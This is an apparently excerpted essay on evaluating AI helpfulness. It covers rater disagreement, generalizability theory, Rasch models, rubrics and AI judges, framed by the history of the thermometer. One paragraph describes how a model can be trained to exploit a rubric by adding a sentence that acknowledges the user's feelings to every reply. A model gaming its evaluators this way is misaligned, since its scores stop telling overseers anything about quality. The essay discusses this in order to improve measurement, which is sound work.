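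Someone also has to choose the time span over which to measure help. An AI-written code fix may save a developer an hour today but create three hours of work for a colleague next spring. A flattering reply may spare a person an unpleasant evening but prolong a quarrel for a year. The longest span is not always the best choice, because so much else happens in a year that it is hard to trace any result back to one reply.

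Ratings may also reflect benefits that the chosen outcome leaves out. One developer in METR's follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If AI makes programming less tiring, a developer could sensibly prefer to use it even when the work takes longer. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and employers get most of the benefit of faster work, but it suggests that people value the tools.

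This defence works for questions about preferences, such as "Would you rather work with AI?", because the developer is the best judge of what she prefers. It doesn't work for "Did AI save you time?", because the answer doesn't depend on what she thinks, and the developers in the 2025 trial got it wrong by 39 percentage points. A general question such as "How helpful was the AI?" could mean either, so an evaluator can't tell which one a user has answered.

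### Which one should decide

When how much a reply helped conflicts with how helpful people found it, which measure should take priority depends on what evidence could show that the reply failed and whether anyone can wait for that evidence.

| Request | What should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, taste or style | The user's rating, repeated after some time | Nothing else could show that the reply failed |
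| Repairing a printer or a program | The effect on the task | The result is plain and comes soon |
| Whether to see a doctor | The effect on users' decisions, with experts judging which decisions are right | Correct advice may change nothing |
| The dose of a medicine | An expert's verdict | Waiting for the outcome could injure someone |
| How to teach a class | Pupils' learning, with experts' verdicts in the meantime | Experts and models may favour the wrong lessons |

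We can trust an expert's verdict in the medicine case because earlier trials have linked doses to patient outcomes. Where there is no such evidence, as with the models' ratings of lessons, an evaluator should treat the verdict as a prediction and test it on a sample of cases before relying on it.

Helpfulness is hardest to measure when the advice is about a quarrel. The user's satisfaction doesn't show that the advice helped, since the other person has interests too, and neither does an apology from the user, who may have been in the right. An evaluator could ask both people a month later whether the advice had made things better, but would still have to decide what to conclude if they disagreed.

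Many ordinary requests need more than one judge. If someone asks for a wedding speech, he is the authority on whether it sounds like him, and the guests decide whether it is funny. But if the speech gives the wrong year for the couple's first meeting, that is an error even if he approves of the speech and the guests laugh.

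## Separating the model's share of a rating from the rater's

If ten guests rate an AI-written wedding speech, their scores will probably differ because some guests are stricter, some prefer a different kind of speech, and some didn't listen closely. An evaluator who collects ratings in the right pattern can estimate how much each of these factors affects the scores, and therefore how much a model's score would change with a different panel.

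### Noise or information

Suppose seven out of ten people call a chatbot's joke offensive. If you think the joke either is offensive or isn't, at least three of the ten must be wrong. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene devised a method that assumes each item has one hidden correct label and estimates those labels together with each rater's error rate. Xu and Jurgens describe many later methods that also treat disagreement as noise around a single truth.

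Other researchers think that a split among raters is itself a finding, since people may find different things offensive without anyone being mistaken. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

Neither attitude suits every task. If seven out of ten people believe a false claim about a medicine, the claim is still false, and the three who reject it may be the only ones who know the subject. For the joke, reporting that 30% of people don't mind it is more informative than labelling it "offensive". Many ratings of AI models fall between these cases, so it helps to have data that can show how much of the disagreement is noise.

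*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and what she really thinks, for example because she is tired or the instructions are unclear. Nobody can observe what she really thinks, but having her rate the same items twice shows how often she disagrees with herself.

*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) collected numerical judgements of images. Scores from different people had a correlation of about 0.67. When the task was repeated five months later, each person's old and new scores had a correlation of 0.79. Very roughly, 67% of the variation in scores was common to everyone, 12% came from lasting differences between people, and 21% came from individuals scoring inconsistently over time. This inconsistency therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the disagreement between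 two people.

The proportions vary a lot between tasks. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, the correlation between any two annotators' first scores was between -0.24 and 0.24. When two of them scored the texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42). Most of the original disagreement therefore can't have come from a lasting difference in outlook. The annotators may have come to understand the task in the same way.

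*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. People rated how similar two AI responses were, and gave very consistent ratings when they saw the same pair again much later in reverse order. But agreement between people on similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect. People seem to have had settled but differing ideas of what counts as similar in meaning.

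Repeat ratings can show that a difference between raters is stable, but not that it is a legitimate disagreement rather than a mistake. A rater who mixes up the ends of the scale may do so both times.

Patterns shared within groups are the other kind of evidence that ratings aren't purely random, since knowing a rater's age, for example, may help to predict how she will rate a new text. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five sets of ratings. For the toxicity of social media comments, a program that used raters' demographic groups predicted individual ratings more accurately than competing programs in every group. For the safety of chatbot conversations, demographics had little influence and the program did worse than a competing one, even though these raters agreed with each other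 less than the raters in any other set.

The safety disagreements could still be more than noise even though they show no group pattern, because two people of the same age and background can have settled but different opinions. An evaluator would need repeat ratings from the same people to tell settled opinions from noise.

### Four parts of a score

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation in a set of scores according to its sources. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that older methods combine all error into one term, so they can't show whether a test needs more raters or more tasks. They applied the theory to the scores that two people and seven AI models gave to essays by 30 students of Chinese. In an evaluation of AI models,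 the models being scored take the students' place.

In the simplest design, every rater scores several replies from every model. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + rater effect + model-by-rater effect + residual

Suppose the overall mean rating is 3.5. Model X usually scores 0.4 above it, and Ann usually gives scores 0.6 below it. Ann also likes X's style more than other raters do, which adds 0.2, and this particular reply is unusually good, which adds 0.5. She gives the reply 3.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 4.0.

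The residual covers everything else, including differences between replies and Ann's mood that day. A fuller analysis would add a term for each request, since some requests are harder for every model, but the simple version is enough to separate the model's effect on a rating from the rater's.

Each effect has a variance component, the part of the spread in scores that comes from that source. Call the components V_m for models, V_r for raters, V_mr for the combination of model and rater, and V_e for the residual. If n raters each score k replies from every model, then

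reliability of rankings = V_m / (V_m + V_mr/n + V_e/(nk))

reliability of absolute scores = V_m / (V_m + V_r/n + V_mr/n + V_e/(nk))

Both run from 0 to 1. A reliability of 0.9 for rankings means that the models' average scores from a second panel of the same size, recruited from the same population, would correlate at about 0.9 with those from the first. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) gives the usual standards as at least 0.80 for decisions about individual models and at least 0.70 for decisions about groups of them.

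V_r appears only in the formula for absolute scores. If Ann marks every model down by 0.6, their order stays the same. Her strictness therefore doesn't matter to a buyer who wants the best model, but it does matter to a company that releases a model only if it scores at least 4.

Suppose the components are 0.20 for models, 0.30 for raters, 0.10 for model by rater and 0.60 for the residual. With 5 raters who each score 20 replies per model, the reliability of rankings is

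0.20 / (0.20 + 0.10/5 + 0.60/100) = 0.20 / 0.226 = 0.88

and the reliability of absolute scores is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30/5 + 0.10/5 + 0.60/100) = 0.20 / 0.286 = 0.70

The evaluator could divide the same 100 ratings per model in other ways:

| Raters | Replies per model for each rater | Rankings | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
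| 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Having a single rater read more replies hardly improves the reliability of rankings. With an unlimited number, her ranking would reflect her own preferences very precisely, because V_e/(nk) would fall to zero. But V_mr/n would stay at 0.10, so reliability could not exceed 0.20/0.30, or 0.67.

This calculation needs estimates of the components from a pilot study in which each rater scores several replies from each model. If Ann scores only one reply from X and gives it a 2, the evaluator can't tell whether she dislikes X's replies in general or that reply was bad.

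Reliability also depends on which models are compared. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* reports a reliability of only 0.60 for one quality and attributes this to nearly every model scoring close to the maximum. If V_m in the example fell from 0.20 to 0.02 because the models were nearly alike, the reliability of rankings with 5 raters would fall from 0.88 to 0.43, even though the raters would disagree no more than before.

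### Strict raters and raters with different tastes

*Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on creative teams with and without generative AI, had four raters score every team's proposals. The strictest gave an average of 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that counts such gaps as disagreement, was close to zero. But the raters' scores for the teams correlated at 0.35 to 0.55 with one another, and the average of all four had a reliability of 0.46 for comparing teams. That is too low for confident decisions, but the ratings are much more useful than the alpha might suggest.

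*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the reliability of a single rater was zero for most of the qualities rated until the analysis allowed for some raters being stricter than others.

The model-by-rater term is a more serious problem for rankings, because it means different raters favour different models. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found an extreme example in their own benchmark. Eight language models used emojis to summarise the emotion of sentences, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored the results for 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. In the paper's first analysis, which compared the gaps between models with the residual variation, 19 of the 28 pairwise gaps were statistically significant.

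That analysis treats the three raters as the only people whose opinions matter. To draw conclusions about Bangla speakers in general, Sadab and Sakhawat compared the variation between models with the model-by-rater variation. The ratio was 0.59, and it would be about 1 if the models were equally good. None of the 28 gaps was significant when they counted each rater, rather than each sentence, as one piece of evidence. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third with the full panel, first without one of the raters and last without another.

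The raters' tastes explain part of this. One rater's scores rose by 0.33 points for each extra emoji, another's rose by 0.09, and the third's barely changed. Models that used many emojis therefore did well with the first rater. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first.

They calculated that three raters could never rank the models reliably, however many sentences they read, and that 27 raters would reach the 0.80 standard. But 27 is probably too few. A ratio below 1 means that the models differed less than we would expect from the raters' conflicting tastes alone, so the standard estimate of V_m is negative. Researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero, and if V_m really is zero, no panel is large enough, because there is no general ranking to find.

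The model-by-rater term is the statistical sign that a ranking depends on the observer, but it doesn't show that all observers are equally right. If one rater checks the facts in each reply and another doesn't, they will favour different models, and the second rater will be making mistakes.

### Correcting for severity

Rater severity affects rankings when raters score different models. Suppose Ann gives model X 3.6 and Ben gives model Y 4.2. Both also score model Z, which gets 3.0 from Ann and 4.0 from Ben. If Ann is always 1 point stricter, Ben would have given X about 4.6, so X is better than Y despite its lower rating. Without Z or some other link between the two raters, an evaluator couldn't separate Ann's severity from the quality of X.

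The many-facet Rasch model does this for a whole panel. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) credits it to Linacre, who in 1989 added rater severity to an older model of how test-takers answer questions. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write it in terms of the odds that a rater picks one score and not the score just below. For AI models, the equation is

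ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where P_k is the probability of score k, θ is the model's ability (or whatever quality people are rating), δ is the difficulty of the item, α is the severity of the rater, and τ_k is a threshold that shows how hard it is to get from score k−1 to score k. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 4 to 5 can be harder than the step from 3 to 4. A plain average treats the two steps as equal.

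For a model with ability θ = 1.5, an item with difficulty δ = 0.5 and a threshold τ = 0.4 between ratings of 4 and 5, the odds of a 5 against a 4 depend on the rater's severity α. With a lenient rater (α = −0.6), θ − δ − α − τ is 1.2, so the odds are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1. With a strict rater (α = 0.6), it is 0 and the odds are even. A program estimates θ, δ, α and τ by finding the values that best fit many ratings. The estimated θ does not depend on whether the model happened to get strict raters.

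The correction relies on strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* points out that the basic version assumes all raters are equally consistent and all items distinguish equally well between good and bad work. Extended versions relax these assumptions, but many still assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which she sees the work, which may be wrong if she gets stricter during the afternoon.

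A more basic limit is that α is one number per rater, so it can represent how strict Ann is but not that she prefers short answers while Ben prefers long ones. An evaluator can add a term for each combination of rater and model. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses such a term to remove the favouritism that an AI judge may show towards models from its own company. But the term would fit Ann's preference for short answers equally well, and removing that would discard a real preference. An evaluator can't tell from the equation which of the two the term has captured.

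Raters who want very different things may need more than one scale. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes a method that sorts raters into clusters with similar perspectives and gives every text a separate score for each cluster. In the paper's application, a text can rank as severely racist on one cluster's scale and mild on another's.

### Whether two groups use the same scale

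Before comparing scores from two groups, an evaluator needs to know whether the scale works the same way for both, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Suppose beginners give models X, Y and Z average scores of 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5, and experts give them 3.8, 3.3 and 2.8. The experts are stricter by 0.7 for every model, so the gaps between models are the same in both groups, although the absolute scores differ. If the experts' scores were 2.8, 3.3 and 3.8 instead, the ranking would be reversed, and no correction for severity could make the groups match.

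To test for this, an evaluator can fit the Rasch model to both groups together and then add a term β for each combination of group and model:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

If every β is close to zero, severity accounts for the differences between the groups. If a β is clearly not zero, that model does better or worse with a group than the group's general severity predicts. HUMAINE's adjustments for voters' age, ethnicity and politics are terms of this kind. The test needs plenty of ratings from each group, because in a small sample even a large β may not be statistically significant.

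Sachdeva and Boudol used the same technique to check nine AI models that rated how hateful social media comments were. They added a term for each combination of AI rater and targeted identity group, and 82 of the 126 terms were significant. Each of the nine raters scored comments about Muslims as more hateful than its overall severity implied, and most scored comments about gay people as less hateful than theirs implied. A single severity figure for each rater would not have shown either pattern.

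They also built one scale from people's ratings and another from the AI models' ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But relative to the milder questions, the AI raters set a much higher bar than people did for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Agreement about order therefore doesn't show that two groups mean the same thing by a score.

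When invariance fails, the groups may have understood the question differently, perhaps because a translation of "helpful" suggests politeness, or they may want different things. Rewording the question and giving examples should narrow a gap caused by different understandings. If the gap stays the same, it becomes more likely that the groups value different things, and separate results for each group would be more useful than a corrected average.

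### More raters or more items

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports that most researchers use one to five raters per item. The research behind that article, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), tested whether that is enough. It simulated two AI models, one whose answers followed the same distribution as people's and one that was slightly worse, and searched for the cheapest mix of items and raters that would let a statistical test tell them apart.

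The number of ratings needed and the best number of raters per item depended mainly on what the test compared. For offensiveness ratings, comparing majority votes required 2,500 ratings and worked best with two raters per item, while comparing the whole spread of opinion required only 1,000 ratings but worked best with 140 raters per item. In all five datasets, 1,000 ratings were enough for at least one kind of comparison, usually with more than ten raters per item.

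A budget of 1,000 ratings with 140 raters per item allows only about seven items. That can be enough in a simulation where one model is worse in the same general way on every item. But real models have different strengths, and seven items would not cover much of what users ask for.

The simulation also treated the ratings of each item as if they came from new people. But a strict rater is usually strict on every item she sees. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating, and the number of ratings needed rose. In one set of comments that raters had labelled in batches, a comparison of majority votes needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500. In a set of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100. When the difference between the two models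 was smaller, even 50,000 ratings of those conversations weren't enough to detect it by majority vote.

When models are ranked by their average scores, a larger panel of raters reduces V_mr/n even if each item is rated only once. A hundred people who each rate different items provide only one rating per item, but their individual tastes largely average out. An earlier study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), found that one rating each on a set of documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings each on half as many, so it recommended buying more items. That advice is compatible with using a larger panel, since the raters can each rate different items. An evaluator needs several ratings of the same item when the aim is to learn how opinion on that item divides.

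A stable ranking may require a large panel of raters. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech systems in Indian languages, the ranking became stable with about 200 raters for five systems and about 100 for seven. The scores were still imprecise at that point, so small gaps between neighbouring systems meant little.

Cost sets a limit in the other direction, because recruiting and training each rater takes money before she has rated anything. If that costs F per rater and each further item costs c, the number of items per rater that gives the most reliable ranking for a fixed budget is

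k = √((V_e / V_mr) × (F / c))

With the components from the earlier example, V_e/V_mr is 6. If F is $24 and c is $1, k is √144, or 12. A budget of $720 then pays for 20 raters who rate 12 items each, and the reliability of rankings is 0.96. The same budget gives a reliability of 0.90 with 5 raters who rate 120 items each, and 0.89 with 28 raters who rate one item each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that for AI raters, every extra item, prompt or repetition is another call to a model, so evaluators can trade items, prompts and repetitions off against one another within a computing budget.

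### Does agreement make a quality primary?

We could use these components to define how observer-dependent a quality is. In the worked example, raters and their combinations with models account for 0.40 of a total variance of 1.20, or a third. The closer this share is to zero, the more "primary" we could call the quality. This definition would replace a philosophical argument with a number, and would allow for qualities that are only partly observer-dependent.

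The main problem is that raters can agree and all be wrong. Suppose a model gives a false date for a battle in a confident, well-written answer, and 50 raters who don't know the date all give the answer 5 for accuracy. The variance between raters is zero, but the ratings measure how accurate the answer seemed, which depends on the raters. Similarly, when several AI models agreed in their ratings of mathematics lessons, those ratings often matched the pupils' progress less well.

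Raters can agree with each other even when their scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol's AI raters agreed well on how violent comments were, with an alpha of 0.76, but the thresholds between the answer options were out of order, so the options didn't work as steps from less to more violent.

Raters can also disagree about a quality that doesn't depend on them. If 50 people guess how many words a long reply contains, both V_r and V_mr could be large, but a program can count the words.

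The rater's share also depends on who is on the panel. A laboratory could reduce it by hiring people with similar backgrounds or by training raters to apply the same standard. Neither step would change the kind of quality they were rating, and users outside the laboratory might still disagree about it as much as before.

Low rater variance supports the prediction that another panel from the same population would give similar scores. It doesn't show that those scores would be correct. To verify a claim about a battle, for example, checking a history book would be more useful than adding 50 raters.

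## Whether rubrics and AI judges turn a rating into a measurement

When people first tried to measure heat, they could check their impressions only against other impressions. They eventually developed the thermometer, which could show that an impression was wrong. If a rubric or an AI judge (a language model that rates other models' outputs) could do the same for helpfulness, ratings would depend much less on who was on the panel.

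### From felt heat to the thermometer

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people came to measure temperature. Isaac (2019) summarises the main steps in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*. People first ranked things as hotter or colder by touch. They noticed that fluids expand and contract roughly in line with those feelings, so they built thermoscopes, which show whether a fluid has expanded but have no numbered scale, and then thermometers, which do have one.

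Thermoscopes and feelings sometimes disagree. Caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, for example, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. According to Isaac, people trusted the device over the feelings that inspired it because it gave more regular results across situations and observers. Locke's bowl of water feels cold to one hand and warm to the other, but a thermoscope in the bowl shows only one level.

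NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, includes his comparison of people's sense of heat to his scratched glasses. The glasses work well enough for him to see the scratches on them. People's sense of heat was also good enough to help them build thermometers, which revealed the faults in that sense. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

A numbered temperature scale needs at least one point that stays the same. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes how hard it was to find one. In 1776, the best thermometers gave boiling points for water that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Steam at a standard pressure turned out to be more reliable than boiling water, but scientists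 had to learn how to produce it under the right conditions.

A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer calibrated at the same fixed points can still give different readings in between, and you can't check which is right without a thermometer you already trust. In the nineteenth century, Henri Victor Regnault instead tested whether thermometers of one kind gave consistent readings when he varied a detail of their construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This consistency was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove that they were right.

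Chang thinks we can't judge this kind of progress by closeness to the truth, because nobody has access to temperature except through instruments. Isaac replies that methods based on different theories sometimes give the same number, as several did for the number of particles in a mole. He takes this agreement as evidence of something in the world that doesn't depend on anyone's interests.

Thermometers introduced a new quantity, temperature, which is different from how hot or cold something feels. A metal railing and a wooden bench left outside all night are at the same temperature, but the railing feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster. Someone with a fever of 39°C may feel cold and shiver. If she thinks her temperature is low, a thermometer can show that she is wrong, but it can't show that she is wrong about feeling cold.

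*Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* (2011) emphasises another difference: a thermoscope can only rank things by temperature, whereas a thermometer shows how large the differences are. Helpfulness ratings are more like thermoscope readings. A reply rated 4 is presumably better than one rated 2, but that doesn't mean it is twice as helpful.

### Splitting a verdict into points

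A rubric replaces a broad question, such as "How helpful was this?", with narrower ones. Suppose doctors write these criteria for replies to a user with chest pain:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +5 |
| Asks about breathlessness | +3 |
| Uses plain language | +2 |
| Recommends a medicine without asking about allergies | −4 |

A reply gets 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for using plain language, but loses 4 for recommending aspirin without asking about allergies. It scores 3 out of a possible 10, or 30%. Raters may disagree about whether the language is plain, but this can change the score by only 2 points. The score still depends on the doctors' opinions, because they chose the criteria and the points. If they had deducted 1 point for the aspirin instead of 4, the same reply would have scored 60%.

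*PReMISE* (2026) treats rubrics as specifications for a measuring instrument and checks them for five properties. A rubric should cover a single kind of behaviour, contain no contradictory rules, and translate into a question with a concrete answer. It should also make clear what counts as a violation, which "uses plain language" probably doesn't. Finally, a rater should be able to apply it using only the request and the reply. This makes scoring easier but excludes criteria such as "the printer works afterwards", so a rubric can meet all five requirements and still omit what matters most to the user.

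Some rubrics guide an overall score without determining it. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which people from East and Southeast Asia ask an AI model for practical help. In one, a Malaysian Chinese father is arranging a tea ceremony at a hotel before his child's wedding. The AI judge had a list of ways to succeed, such as advising him to get the permitted rituals in writing, and ways to fail, such as missing a conflict between the rituals and the hotel's safety rules. The model dealt with the fire risk from incense only after the father pointed out that it had missed it. The judge gave the model 5 out of 5 for helpfulness, but another judge could reasonably have given a 4.

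Raters can also agree on every fact and still give different scores. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human examiners with AI judges on essays from the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three AI judges agreed about which legal citation one candidate had left out, but the exam's regulation didn't specify which band such an answer belonged in. One examiner chose a low band, the other two chose a high one, and the AI judges chose one in the middle. The study found the same split among 29 raters.

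The bar council could end this disagreement by adding a sentence to the regulation. The examiners would then give more consistent scores, but only because the council had chosen a rule, much as the writer of an answer key has to choose how to count the days between two dates.

### What a countable rubric counts

Unclear wording can produce extreme disagreement between judges. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Cylingo, used AI judges to score emotional support from language models. One scale was for how badly a model contradicted itself. A Claude judge gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more, and a GPT judge gave 218 of those a low score. The most likely explanation is that the instructions didn't make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none.

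The team also rewrote a rubric so that judges could count things instead of forming an impression. The spread between strong judges' scores fell by 85%, and these judges gave identical scores in 19 of 20 cases. The scores of a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed. The test was small and the company was assessing its own rubric, but the result is plausible because competent judges should agree on a count.

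A countable rubric may not measure the same thing as the original. One quality in the study was advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when a user wants to be heard. A countable version might use the number of suggestions the model made before the user requested any. A model could then get a perfect score by repeating "That sounds hard", and lose points for gently telling a bereaved user that she could ask for time off work.

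Across 50 models in the study, the share of turns with unsolicited advice had a correlation of only −0.34 with the judges' scores for restraint. The team detected advice from the wording, which is a crude method, so a better count might correlate more strongly. But a correlation this weak suggests that the scores depended on much more than the amount of advice.

The AI judges also agreed much less with people than with one another. On 74 support conversations between real people, their scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.85 with one another, but only about 0.40 with participants' ratings. Huang and colleagues point out that people's own ratings of such conversations correlate at only about 0.45, so an AI judge could hardly do much better. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested their rubric with human raters, so it is unclear whether it measures what people mean by good support.

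A rubric that judges apply consistently may still be easy to game. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that the PReMISE researchers compared rubrics from several sources and found none that were at once reliable, good at predicting people's preferences and hard to exploit. For example, if every judge awards a point for a sentence that acknowledges the user's feelings, a developer can train a model to include one in every reply. The judges will still agree, but because every reply earns the point, it will no longer distinguish attentive replies from careless ones.

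### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

An AI judge usually gives nearly the same score when it rates the same reply twice with the same prompt. This shows that the score is repeatable with that prompt, but not that it is valid. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that such reruns measure only the randomness in how the judge picks words. A slightly different prompt might change every score. In the study by Huang and colleagues, switching to another judge produced about 15 times as much variation as rerunning the same one.

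Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested this with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve AI judges each scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam three times, from 0 to 1,000. Nine judges met the usual consistency standard of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two runs.

But the judges differed greatly in severity. On average, Llama 3.3 scored essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the 219-point gap. On a set of English essays, the average scores of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

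With a pass mark of 600, one strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, would have failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. Averaging its scores over more runs wouldn't make it less strict.

Sunkavalli couldn't show that severity matters for rankings. Sunkavalli ranked the judges by how well they agreed with the human scores, then corrected for severity and ranked them again. Some judges changed places, but the largest change was well within what chance could produce. The test could detect only large effects, so a smaller one is still possible.

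This result covers only the order of the judges. The judges also disagreed about which essays were better, so switching judges could change which pupil comes first. This disagreement accounted for 14% of the variation in scores, almost as much as the 17% due to differences in severity, which alone would leave the essays in the same order.

### When the rater matters more than the person

In the essay study, differences between essays were still the largest source of variation. *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) found the opposite for depression. The study used recorded interviews with 189 people who had filled in a questionnaire about eight symptoms. Language models read each interview and estimated the person's answers to the questionnaire. The usual threshold for further assessment is a total score of 10 out of 24.

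Lin combined 11 models with different prompts, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters. Lasting differences between the people being rated explained only 10.5% of the variation in symptom scores, while the choice of model explained 30.0%. In 86 new interviews, the figures were 13.0% and 26.2%. Most of the remaining variation came from combinations, such as a particular model with a particular answer format.

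These percentages depend on which raters Lin included, and some of the 880 were worse than chance at identifying people with a positive questionnaire result. Even with a single neutral prompt and format, though, the choice of model explained about three times as much as the person. A more serious limitation is that the models were fairly small, ran on a local computer, and answered without first reasoning in writing. The larger models ranked people better, so the best current models might depend less on such choices. The questionnaire also isn't a diagnosis, but that doesn't affect how much the raters disagreed.

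Psychologists often check whether a test's questions give results consistent with each other, and most of the raters did very well on this check. But across raters, this consistency was almost unrelated to how well they identified people above the threshold (a correlation of 0.02). Lin suggests that a model may form one overall impression of a person, right or wrong, and base its ratings of all eight symptoms on it.

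The ratings may also have picked up something besides depression. They tracked symptoms of post-traumatic stress about as closely as they tracked depression, but the two conditions often occur together, so this doesn't show that the models confused them. People who talked more were also more likely to get a high score than their questionnaires would predict. An open-tube thermoscope has a similar weakness, because its level changes with air pressure as well as heat.

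### Changing details that shouldn't matter

Regnault's test works for AI judges too. An evaluator can change something unrelated to the quality being rated and check whether the scores stay the same.

Rubrics and AI judges often don't turn a rating into a measurement. In one of Lin's answer formats, the models replied with a letter, where A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day". Reversing the letters changed the share of people above the threshold by 21 percentage points for the median model and by 85 for one model. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions for scoring essays, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

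Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions in their study of hate speech, so that the models answered the question about genocide first. The five most capable models' scores didn't change significantly, but the other four models' scores fell. For one of those four, the odds of choosing a more hateful option over the one just below it fell by almost half. All nine models rated comments as more hateful than the median human rater did. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to rate comments as less hateful, so better models may reduce some of these differences.

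Passing such a test is good evidence that a judge's ratings are stable, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. In Lin's study, raters whose scores changed less when the prompt was reworded tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.71). But choosing the most stable version of each model worked no better than using the questionnaire's own wording with numbered answers. The test was useful mainly for rejecting bad raters, much as Regnault's results were a reason to reject mercury thermometers.

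### An instrument or one more observer

The best reason to call an AI judge an instrument is that an evaluator can freeze it. If a laboratory keeps the model, prompt and software, another laboratory can run the same judge on the same replies next year. An evaluator can't keep a human panel the same, because people get tired, change their minds and leave. An evaluator can also freeze the GPT-2 metric for warmth.

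In practice, many judges are hard to freeze because they run on their developers' servers. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. In May 2026, Huang and colleagues found that five older Claude models they had wanted to use as judges were no longer available. The newer versions in Sunkavalli's study scored the same essays differently:

| Old judge | New judge | Change in average score |
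|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched its AI grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between years, its average score would fall by 133 points even if its pupils wrote equally well. Ratings may also change when the model stays the same. When Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B as a compressed file with different software, the median version of that rater changed its decision on 21% of the people.

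In deciding whether an AI judge is just one more observer, whether anyone can resolve a disagreement between two judges matters more than the fact that changing the judge changes the score. Changing the glass in a mercury thermometer also changed its readings, and that didn't make the thermometer an observer.

If two thermometers disagree, we can put both in steam, which has a known temperature, and correct them. The nearest equivalent for AI judges is a set of cases that people have already scored. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct each judge's average, which almost eliminated the false 133-point fall. But the judges' typical error on other essays only dropped from 191 points to 160. With the strict Nova Lite judge, 26% of all essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark.

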